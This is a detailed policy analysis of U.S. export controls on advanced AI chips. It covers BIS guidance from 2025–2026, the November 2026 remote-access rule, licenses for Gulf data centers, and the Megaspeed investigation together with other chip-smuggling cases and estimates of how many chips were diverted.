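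BIS also advised sellers to look more closely at data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers, or about 7,000 H100s on the same assumption. It recommended that sellers get a written statement from the data center about its infrastructure and its right to host the end user, then visit the site or send an independent auditor. The auditor would have had a narrower job than the outside assessor under Supplement No. 10, checking whether the site could run the chips but not whether it was secure.

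Some of the signs fit too many honest buyers. One is that a customer bought no advanced chips before October 2022, and another is that it bought some before then but has bought many more since. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the two signs together describe most of the companies that have built AI data centers. A seller could not investigate all these companies closely and would have to rely on more specific signs.

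The questions about cloud customers also left gaps. The warning sign covers any use by companies headquartered in China. The statement that BIS suggested sellers request from cloud providers covers all the countries of concern, but only the training of AI models. Neither mentions the user's parent company. In the earlier example, the Malaysian operator could have honestly given both assurances about the Singapore startup if it did not know the startup was training a model for its Chinese parent.

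The guidance did not create a license requirement, and BIS said companies that already collected customer statements could keep their own methods. It still had some legal effect, because many export violations depend on what a company knew or had reason to know, and a seller that ignores a published warning sign will find it harder to claim ignorance. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* argued for this reason that the May 2025 documents added to companies' duties on the day BIS claimed to be removing a burden.

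### Training models for companies from countries of concern

In a policy statement of the same date, BIS (2025) updated its older opinions that renting out computing power was not an export. It named three activities that might need a license:

- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train a model for a company headquartered in a country of concern;
- changing the use or user of chips that a provider already holds, so that they train such a model;
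- helping with such training, if the helper is a U.S. person.

A license was necessary only if the party knew that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Knowing that the customer was Chinese was not enough. The policy statement therefore covered models of any size but only for those uses, while the training limits in Supplement No. 10 applied to models of at least 10^26 operations whatever their purpose. For example, the statement covered a small model for a Chinese intelligence agency but not a very large chatbot for Chinese consumers.

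The second activity matters most to operators. By treating a new use of the chips as a transfer, BIS claimed authority over them even when nobody had moved or sold them. An operator that bought its chips lawfully could later need a license because of a new customer. BIS built the remote-access rule on the same idea.

BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for this kind of training even if they had not broken any rule. A listing would probably harm a data-center operator that depends on American chips more than a fine would.

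### The uncertainty about Chinese subsidiaries

When BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters could not be sure whether the 2023 license requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still applied. In January 2025 BIS had moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, from a section on end users into the section that contained the rule's new worldwide requirement.

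Baker McKenzie told clients that the older requirement probably still applied, but it cited the section that BIS had moved these chips out of. BIS answered on May 31, 2026, more than a year after the announcement. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad still needed a license, because that requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule.

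According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026), subsidiaries of Chinese AI companies in places such as Malaysia may have received the best American chips in the meantime, though it was unclear how many. BIS allowed "bona fide" data-center operators to keep using, storing and servicing their chips until further notice, and did not try to undo the sales to those subsidiaries.

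### Licenses for data centers in the Gulf

Data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had needed licenses for advanced chips since 2023. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had obtained licenses that September to ship the Emirates chips with the combined computing power of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s, or about 19,000 H100s.

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. According to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which are Nvidia Blackwell chips. If a GB300 is as fast as the GB200 in Anthropic's comparison, 35,000 of them equal about 88,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. The figure could be higher in TPP, because TPP uses the bit length that gives the highest result and Blackwell chips can also work with 4-bit numbers.

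Each approval was therefore of the same order as the 100,000 H100s that a national VEU could have installed in one country by the end of 2025, and well above the 50,000 that all license applicants in a middle-group country would have shared over three years. G42 and Humain received roughly what the AI Diffusion Rule had reserved for operators that accepted Supplement No. 10, but they did so through individual licenses.

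The Commerce Department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. The requirements may not have been final when it announced the sales. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that BIS was still "engaging" with both companies about them and planned to monitor compliance.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether G42 has to count its chips, vet its staff or turn away particular customers. The conditions could be stricter than Supplement No. 10 or much weaker. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* recommended publishing the conditions as part of a clear roadmap for exports to the Gulf. The institute wanted the United States to build more AI infrastructure with partners abroad, so it was not opposed to the sales.

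There is a case for keeping some conditions confidential, because a description of a site's alarms could help a burglar. But disclosing general duties, such as reporting chips every six months, would not help a thief, and it would show other companies what they must prepare to get a license. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, any operator in Brazil or Kenya could have read its duties before applying.

### Sales to China and the screening of remote users

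In January 2026 BIS made it easier to sell certain AI chips to China itself. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications, provided the exporter supplied certifications and supporting information. The change applied to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits admitted the Nvidia H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 but faster memory.

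The policy did require buyers to screen remote users. For each application, the exporter had to:

- obtain the buyer's description of how it checked customers, and send it to BIS;
- list any intended users of rented computing power who were located in China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or had their headquarters or ultimate parent there;
- confirm that no military, weapons-related or Entity List user would get remote access to the chips;
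- verify that a buyer renting out the chips would not pass on model weights trained on them to users who were not named in the application, unless BIS agreed;
- describe the buyer's physical security.

Other conditions limited the computing power sent to China to half of what the exporter had shipped to American customers in the same product. They also required an independent laboratory in the United States to test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips were no more powerful than the exporter had stated.

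These terms revived several of the VEU duties but changed who certified compliance. An approved VEU operator would have certified its own conduct, whereas under the China policy an American exporter vouched for a Chinese buyer's customers and guards, which it had limited means to check. BIS promised to confirm the certifications "routinely," using any method it thought appropriate. BIS had previously needed a special agreement with China to inspect approved factories there, and the new policy contained no such agreement.

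The list of remote users was also of limited use. For a data center in China, it could include nearly every customer, but only those the buyer intended to serve when the exporter applied. The policy did not require updates as customers came and went, whereas the national VEU's customer list was due twice a year.

The more lenient review applied only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumed denial when a Chinese company wanted the same chips for a data center in another country. A Chinese cloud company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur. It could, however, rent H200s in Kuala Lumpur without a license.

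### What triggers the remote-access rule

BIS (2026) closed much of this gap in November 2026 by issuing the remote-access rule, which added section 744.24 to the EAR. According to the press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips while providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a country of concern.

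Dividing 12 million by the H100's TPP of 15,824 gives 758 chips, less than half of the yearly allowance under the January 2025 rule's small-order exception. Running without a break at peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore applies to many customers who rent too few chips to train a leading model. It covers running models as well as training them.

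The Singapore startup in the earlier example would have exceeded the threshold, since its 20,000 H100s come to about 316 million TPP, 26 times the limit. Its Chinese parent would have counted even though the startup itself was headquartered in Singapore. The startup could no longer have avoided attention by renting 5,000 chips from each of four operators, because each contract would have been more than six times the limit. To keep every contract under the limit, it would have needed at least 27 operators.

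The wording also affects the data center's other customers. The license requirement covers chips going to a data center that provides this much computing to Chinese companies, not only the chips those companies will use. Suppose an operator in India rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company and then orders 10,000 more for Indian banks. If the seller knows about the Chinese customer, it needs a license for the whole order. The operator therefore has a strong reason to turn Chinese customers away or move them to a separate site.

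BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls," but it treats renting more leniently than buying. It reviews rental applications case by case, while a Chinese company that wants to buy the same chips for its own data center in India faces a presumption of denial.

TPP measures how fast chips are, not how long a customer uses them. By that measure alone, a customer that rents 800 H100s for a day is above the threshold, and one that rents 700 for ten years is below it. The Bureau of Industry and Security also left unclear how an operator should add up several small customers, because it described the threshold in one place as computing for "an entity" and in another as computing for "companies." An operator that rents 100 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies would be safer counting all 1,000 together.

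### Linked data centers and later changes of use

An operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing its Chinese customers among several connected sites, because the threshold also applies to linked data centers. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Three linked sites that each rent 300 H100s to Chinese companies together provide about 14.2 million TPP, which exceeds the limit.

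Cloud companies often connect their sites in this way so that one can take over when another fails. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to work out whether BIS would count them together and whether to separate the computing that serves companies from countries of concern. Separating it would make it easier to stay within the limit but could make the service less reliable for those customers.

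The license requirement can arise long after the original sale. If an operator bought 5,000 chips for local customers and later wants to give 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it needs a license first. Whoever makes the change, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must get the license, even if they bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export.

BIS also narrowed an exemption that usually frees foreign-made products from the EAR if U.S. parts make up less than a set share of their value. Exporters cannot use it for servers or other equipment containing the covered chips if they know the equipment will go to a data center above the threshold.

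Knowledge remains the main limit on a seller's liability. A supplier that asked sensible questions and received false answers has a defense, but the operator that gave those answers does not. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centers and chip exporters to check their customers thoroughly for direct or indirect owners from countries of concern. These checks cover more companies than the trigger does. For example, a Singaporean company with a 10 percent Chinese shareholder does not count toward the 12 million TPP, but an operator is still supposed to identify the shareholder, in case tracing it reveals a controlling parent.

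The rule leaves Chinese customers one obvious alternative, renting chips in the United States. BIS wrote section 744.24 to control exports to data centers abroad and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to apply when Nvidia sells chips to a data center in Ohio. The American operator would still have to consider the May 2025 policy statement if it learned that the customer was working for Chinese military intelligence.

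### The exemption for recommender systems

No license is needed for computing that runs commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or posts that a website shows each user. BIS gave online retailers and social media companies as examples and argued that their systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese shopping site can therefore rent more than 758 H100s in Malaysia to choose which products to show its customers.

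The exemption covers ordinary commerce, but operators will find it hard to apply. Companies train large recommender systems on the same chips they use for language models, and a customer that rents the chips for one purpose can switch to the other in minutes. As with the AI Diffusion Rule's limits on training, operators have to rely largely on customers' declarations and usage patterns.

A company that uses one cluster for both purposes is even harder to classify. For example, a social media company might use the same 2,000 chips to run recommendations during the day and train a chatbot at night. The operator's safest course would be to apply for a license.

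### Services already running in November 2026

Many operators were already renting chips to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule. To continue, those above the threshold must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026. Otherwise, they may "face future export restrictions."

The deadline is tight because an operator must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. BIS has up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President. An operator that applied on the first day might therefore not get an answer until the last day, even if BIS met its time limit. An operator that spent a month studying the rule before applying might have to suspend service while it waited.

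The threatened restrictions could mean that BIS refuses to license the operator's next chips or puts the operator on the Entity List. Either would seriously threaten a company that planned to expand, but not one that already had all the chips it wanted.

The legality of past rentals is also disputed. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says the rule considerably narrows BIS's older position on cloud computing but does not, on its face, reverse it entirely. If BIS argued that earlier rentals had needed a license, operators would have a strong reply, because BIS had said otherwise in published opinions for many years.

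### Five more countries

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Most other countries outside the old license groups, such as India and Poland, again have no general license requirement.

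Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this license if the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can keep expanding in Malaysia without one, while a Malaysian, French or Japanese competitor has to apply. The AI Diffusion Rule treated companies from the listed allies much like American ones, so in this respect the new rule is harder on allied companies. The limit on Chinese customers still applies to American operators, so one in Malaysia that provides those customers with more than 12 million TPP needs a license like any other operator.

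BIS also put pressure on governments. It said it would watch for countries that tolerated evasion, and it listed possible consequences, including import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the U.S. export-control system. The new rule relies more on threats than the AI Diffusion Rule, under which Washington would have offered governments larger quotas in return for their assurances.

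### The instruments compared

The table compares the VEU duties in the Bureau of Industry and Security's Supplement No. 10 with the four instruments that followed.

| | VEU status, January 2025 | Guidance, May 2025 | G42 and Humain licenses, November 2025 | China sales policy, January 2026 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries the duty | Approved operator | Mainly chip sellers, also operators and U.S. persons | The two companies | Exporter, with information from the buyer | Sellers, owners and operators |
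| Trigger | Accepting the status | Knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose | Accepting the license | Applying for case-by-case review | More than 12 million TPP for companies from countries of concern |
| Customer checks | Due diligence by the operator's own method | Suggested statement about training for such companies | Unpublished | Description of checks and list of certain remote users | Headquarters, ownership and control |
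| Security standards | NIST controls, guards, staff vetting | None | Unpublished | Description of physical security | None in the trigger, though a license can add them |
| Reporting | Chips every six months, and any breach | None | Required, details unpublished | Certifications and test results before export | By sellers using the exclusion for U.S. companies |
| Penalty | Loss of status, denial of chips, fines | Fines or prosecution if a violation occurs, possible Entity List | Unpublished, beyond ordinary export law | Denial of the license, ordinary export penalties | Ordinary export penalties, future restrictions on existing services |

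Checks on customers are the best-preserved duty. They appear in some form in every instrument with published terms and became more demanding between 2025 and 2026. Detailed security standards for the building, the network and the staff were cut back the most. An operator in India with no Chinese customers can now buy any number of H100s without guards, an outside assessor or a plan to protect model weights. The public rules also no longer require a regular count of chips, although the Gulf licenses may.

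This shift follows from a narrower aim. The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to keep Chinese companies from using chips and model weights, to protect them from theft, and to limit who could build large clusters. The remote-access rule deals almost entirely with use by Chinese companies. One clear advantage over Supplement No. 10 is that the operator does not have to guess how much computing a Chinese customer may have.

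### What happened to Data Center VEU

The repeal most probably returned Data Center VEU to its October 2024 form rather than abolishing it. BIS had created the status in a separate rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), before the AI Diffusion Rule split the status in two and added Supplement No. 10.

In November 2026 BIS rescinded the worldwide license requirement and "other regulatory changes implemented by the AI Diffusion rule." That rule had introduced the split and the supplement, and BIS amended part 748 of the EAR, which contains the VEU provisions. Morrison Foerster lists two parts of the January 2025 rule as surviving, and neither includes the split or the supplement. The AI Diffusion Rule did not create the October 2024 program, so repealing the rule would not by itself remove the program.

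If this reading is right, operators can again apply for a validated end-user status, but one that has no universal and national versions, fixed quotas or the 19 paragraphs of Supplement No. 10. BIS would set the conditions in a letter to each operator. Some duties would be heavier than under the January 2025 version, including reporting on customers' use and broadly excluding Chinese-made equipment.

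The status could also be more useful now than before. In 2024, eligibility depended on whether exports of advanced chips to a country required a license, and exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now do. If BIS applies the same test, a Malaysian operator could seek one standing approval instead of a license for each purchase. BIS has not announced any plan to use the program this way.

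### Reactions and the comment period

On November 17, before the rule took effect, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

American coverage linked the rule's timing to events at Nvidia. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving the company's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, connected it with suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-center company with an office in Singapore, had sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Morrison Foerster also mentioned predictions of intense congressional oversight. Law firms had long expected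 some of the rule's provisions, so it was not wholly a reaction to the scandal.

The new control depends on where the customer or its parent is headquartered, so it can apply to a data center in France or India. Some early reports got this wrong. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described new restrictions on data centers in countries under U.S. arms embargoes, but advanced chips for those countries had already needed a license for years.

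BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies focus their comments on the 12 million TPP threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers. Operators may also want BIS to explain how to verify that a customer is running a recommender system. The comment period closes 29 days before existing services need licenses, so BIS will have little time to change the requirements first.

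## How far operators can be relied on: cases of diverted and rented chips

No data center is publicly known to have held VEU status, so nobody can measure how well approved operators would have policed their customers and themselves. The problems BIS wanted them to prevent occurred, or may have occurred, at data centers without the status. The best-documented example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the United States has investigated since 2024.

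### Megaspeed

Megaspeed buys AI servers, installs them in other companies' data centers and rents out the computing power. It began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, and had changed owners twice by November 2023, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. Nvidia made it an official cloud partner four days after the second sale. Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. Customs data show that by November 2025 it had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, into Malaysia and Indonesia. More than half were Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China.

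Investigators want to know who controls Megaspeed and whether any of its chips went to China. If Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, it needed a license for these chips. By early December 2026, no government had publicly answered either question.

| Date | Authority | Action or finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | U.S. Commerce Department | Opened an investigation after noticing suspicious activity |
| February 2025 | Singapore police and customs | Began investigating suspected false declarations in server purchases by Megaspeed and other companies |
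| June 2025 | BIS, with Singapore police | Checked Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive |
| February 2026 | Singapore police | Found insufficient evidence that the former chief executive had committed an offense, but concluded that she had knowingly played down her role in the company |
| November 13, 2026 | Malaysia's trade ministry | Said it had never cleared Megaspeed and was checking whether its chips had left the country |
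| November 23, 2026 | BIS | Put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List |

Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) describes the Singapore findings and a joint statement by the U.S. Commerce and Justice Departments. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that BIS based the Entity List decision on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any had occurred. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against the company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

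Accounts conflict on how many chips Megaspeed has in its data centers. Nvidia said it had inspected the sites several times and found every chip in place. Epoch AI reads Bloomberg's reporting as suggesting that Megaspeed's Malaysian sites hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported.

Electricity supply provides a rough check. The data-center company Bridge had set aside 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed at Megaspeed's largest site by far, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is enough for about 49,000 H100s, while 136,000 would need 190 megawatts. Megaspeed's smaller sites would therefore have had to supply more than 120 megawatts. The gap does not prove diversion, since some chips may use less power or have been in storage, but BIS listed this kind of mismatch as a warning sign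 in May 2025.

Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) carries a later Bloomberg report that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder. That link alone does not show that the chips came from Megaspeed.

### What validated status would have changed at Megaspeed

Megaspeed owned the chips, so it would have had to apply for VEU status itself and take responsibility for screening customers, counting chips and reporting breaches. Bridge, which ran the building, would only have had to give written assurances about duties such as guarding the site.

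The application would probably have been the best safeguard. Megaspeed would have had to describe its ownership, and Supplement No. 10 excluded companies under Chinese influence. Reviewers would have seen a recent Chinese parent, two quick sales and plans to spend hundreds of times the company's cash. Any of the four departments on the review committee could have blocked the application. Without approval, Megaspeed would have had to rely on small orders and a share of Malaysia's much smaller license quota.

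False information about who ran the company could have caused this review to fail. The Singapore police conclusion about the former chief executive shows that even investigators with the power to question people may not get honest answers. Nvidia reported that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. That may be true, but it does not establish who controlled the company.

If BIS had approved Megaspeed, the quota would have limited its growth. Half of its 136,000 chips, or 68,000, equaled about 172,000 H100s if they were as fast as the GB200 in Anthropic's comparison, even without the other half. A national VEU could have installed up to 100,000 H100s per country by the end of 2025, so Megaspeed would have needed approval in both Malaysia and Indonesia.

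The six-month chip accounts would have required Megaspeed to state how many chips it had at each site, and BIS could have compared those figures with sellers' records. Tens of thousands of missing chips would have been hard to explain as breakage, since a 1 percent failure rate over six months would account for only 1,360 of 136,000 chips. To hide a large gap, Megaspeed would have had to report chips that were not there, and an inspection could have exposed that quickly. If 30 percent of the racks were missing, an inspector who checked for ten at random would have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one gone.

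However, the inspector would have had to visit the right place with a complete list. The June 2025 check took place in Singapore, but Megaspeed's chips were in Malaysia and Indonesia. New York Times reporters who visited the Singapore office found two employees, according to *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Officials from Malaysia's trade ministry visited data centers that Megaspeed's local subsidiary used, but the ministry later said it made those visits as routine monitoring and had not cleared any company, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

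BIS might also have been slow to withdraw the status from an operator under suspicion, although removal would have taken only a majority vote. The committee that decides on VEU approvals also decides on the Entity List, and it listed Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026) reports that four departments had wanted the listing for months. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary blamed Commerce for the delay, while President Trump said the Commerce Secretary was being careful not to upset China.

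### Chinese companies renting chips in Malaysia

The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models there on servers with Nvidia chips and take the models back to China (as cited in Fortune, 2025). Malaysia's government said it was verifying the report. The Chinese technology company Alibaba rented Nvidia chips from Megaspeed.

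Such rentals were generally lawful at the time. The New York Times wrote that serving customers in China remotely was "not necessarily illegal" but could be if a Chinese company was behind the operation. Nvidia defended the rentals as a way to preserve American leadership in AI, while some U.S. officials and politicians called them a loophole.

VEU status would have made these rentals more visible but would not have stopped most of them. Alibaba's name would have appeared in the customer lists that a national VEU sent to BIS. But the limit on training advanced models would still have let the engineers train a smaller model and take it home, as in the earlier example of the Singapore startup.

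This case is therefore weak evidence that operators are unreliable enforcers. Operators had nothing illegal to report in ordinary rentals until the remote-access rule of November 2026 set a limit for them to enforce.

Four days after that rule took effect, BIS listed Apex Enterprise Solutions in the same notice as Megaspeed. CNBC identified Apex as an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, and Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. BIS cited the risk of diversion, so the listing does not show that Alibaba's earlier rentals were unlawful.

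### Smuggling cases in court

The U.S. government has charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling since President Trump returned to office, according to the joint statement. In the largest case that Epoch AI describes, prosecutors allege, but have not yet proven, that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China through an intermediary.

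According to that account, the servers went to China without passing through an honest operator's data center. No operator could have noticed, and duties such as guarding a building or checking cloud customers would have been irrelevant. The worldwide license requirement would have mattered more, because the intermediary would have needed a license, VEU status or an exception.

The exception for small orders would have been hard to use for so many chips. Megaspeed's imports cost about $34,000 per chip, which makes a yearly allowance of 1,700 H100s worth about $58 million, so moving $2.5 billion worth would have taken more than 40 yearly allowances. However, the rule relied on sellers to collect buyers' certificates and notify BIS, and that safeguard fails if the seller's own employees take part, as prosecutors allege here.

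The Wire China (2026) reports that the Justice Department announced a smaller case, Operation Gatekeeper, on December 8, 2025, and that the alleged smugglers sought about 7,000 chips and tried to operate inside the United States. Two defendants have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston. A buyer in Texas does not need an export license, so VEU status would not have applied until someone tried to send the chips abroad.

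In November 2026, Singapore charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 chips. Singapore's investigation of Dell and Supermicro servers shipped to Malaysia was already public in March 2025 (Gao and Hawkins, 2025, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*).

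### How many chips smugglers have diverted

Published figures vary widely because they measure different things. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified individual shipments. According to Epoch AI, the Financial Times reported a total for the months after the United States restricted the H20. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case valued a single alleged scheme. The last column of the table converts each value into a number of chips, at prices between $25,000 and $34,000 per chip.

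| Source | What it covers | Value | Approximate chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS | 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China, 2023–2025 | $13.4 million | 400–540 |
| Financial Times | AI chips smuggled from April to July 2025 | More than $1 billion | 30,000–40,000 or more |
| U.S. prosecutors | Alleged diversion by Supermicro employees | $2.5 billion | 74,000–100,000 |

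The conversion is rough because smuggled chips may cost more than legal ones, which would lower the counts, and some of the H20s and older chips cost less, which would raise them. Adding the figures could count some servers twice, since the Financial Times total could include servers from the Supermicro case.

The C4ADS figure has the clearest basis, but it is a minimum because it covers only what the group could identify. Its 50 shipments averaged $268,000, about the price of one eight-chip server, which suggests small traders rather than large cloud companies. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, through sellers without credentials.

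Even 100,000 Blackwell chips would be less than 2 percent of the roughly 15 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimated chipmakers had delivered worldwide, but they would be enough for a very large cluster. On these figures, diversion has not come close to giving China unrestricted access to American chips, although it could have supplied a few leading developers.

Operator duties would have helped mainly with chips that reached a large data center before being diverted. The possible shortfall at Megaspeed is the only published example of this involving tens of thousands of chips. The C4ADS shipments and the alleged Supermicro scheme, by contrast, moved through traders and intermediaries.

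### Why operators could make good enforcers

A government can identify, visit and put pressure on the operators of large data centers more easily than it can follow thousands of resellers. Few companies run buildings with 68 megawatts of power, which take years to plan and cannot be moved, whereas a smuggler can register a new trading company in a few days.

Operators also know things that governments don't, including how much electricity each tenant uses, when servers arrive and leave, and who pays the bills. Oracle's Glueck made a similar point about cloud providers. A landlord could have noticed that a tenant's chip purchases did not fit its space, but only if someone had told the landlord how many chips the tenant had bought.

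Finally, most large operators want more chips and more money to house them. Bridge told its lenders in February 2026 that it had replaced Megaspeed with Zenlayer, a cloud company based in Los Angeles. Bridge did not give a reason, but it was seeking new loans at the time, and a tenant under criminal investigation could have put them at risk. By March it was in talks to raise $6 billion for Thailand and to double an existing loan to at least $5 billion.

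Lenders reacted even more broadly in November. About half of all financing deals for planned data centers in Malaysia were on hold, according to bankers cited in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Then DayOne, another large operator in Malaysia, dropped Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix after BIS put it on the Entity List, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

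The timing weakens this evidence. Bridge acted eight months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and two months after Bloomberg's investigation, and DayOne waited for an official listing. Neither is known to have found a problem itself. The cases suggest that operators will remove a customer once a government or newspaper has named it, which is useful but much less than BIS expected of validated operators.

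Removing a tenant can also make chips harder to find. Nvidia had seen large numbers of Megaspeed's servers at Bridge's site in late 2025, and it is unclear where they went after Zenlayer took over the space. An owner with validated end-user status would have had to report the move the next time it accounted for its chips.

### Why they might fail, and what could be done about it

Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* argued that export controls assume intermediaries will enforce limits on use across borders and for years, even though unmet Chinese demand gives them a reason not to. At $2 per chip per hour, the 49,000 H100s that could fit in Megaspeed's space at Bridge would earn about $860 million a year. An operator that turned away its main customer would lose that income immediately, but it might never be punished for keeping the customer.

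An operator that is growing quickly may value access to future chips more than this income, but one that has stopped expanding or expects to close soon has less reason to. BIS could reduce the conflict of interest by giving duties to companies that do not profit from the final customer, such as landlords and lenders. A landlord also earns rent from its tenant, but Bridge found a replacement tenant for all 68.4 megawatts, so it had much less to lose than Megaspeed.

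Hidden ownership is a harder problem. C4ADS used Megaspeed, whose ownership passed through a British Virgin Islands entity and a Singapore shell company within months, as its example of opaque corporate ownership. An operator checking a customer like that would have found a legitimate Singapore owner in the register. Governments can investigate further because they can use police powers and intelligence and ask each other for help. This is a reason for officials to check the largest customers themselves, and to check again whenever a company changes hands.

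Operators also lose track of who uses their computing power when a customer rents it to someone else. At Bridge's site, the landlord dealt with Megaspeed, and Megaspeed dealt with customers such as Alibaba. The new tenant, Zenlayer, also sells cloud services, so Bridge still may not know who uses the machines. Contracts could require every reseller to identify its customers and to require those customers to do the same. This would help with honest resellers, and a dishonest one would have to lie in writing, which prosecutors could use as evidence.

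A host government may also protect a local operator or have other priorities. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that it did not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but expected companies to take them into account. Importing AI chips into Malaysia required no permit. Malaysian police had been investigating alleged diversion since April 2025, but the home minister would not say whether they had found evidence (Malaysiakini, *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*, 2026). Singapore's prime minister said his government was looking only at whether Megaspeed had broken Singapore's laws (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

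Neither government has simply shielded its companies, however. Singapore joined the American check on Megaspeed and has charged several people over server purchases. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to send powerful American AI chips out of the country or through it. In June 2026, its customs officers announced that they had seized 72 servers worth nearly 53 million ringgit that had passed through Kuala Lumpur's airport without permits, according to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026).

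These Malaysian measures apply to chips that leave the country. The ministry did not mention any Malaysian limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies, so customs officers would have no reason to stop an operator from doing so. To prevent such rentals, Washington would have to rely on the operator's wish to keep buying American chips, or persuade Malaysia to adopt a similar rule for rentals.
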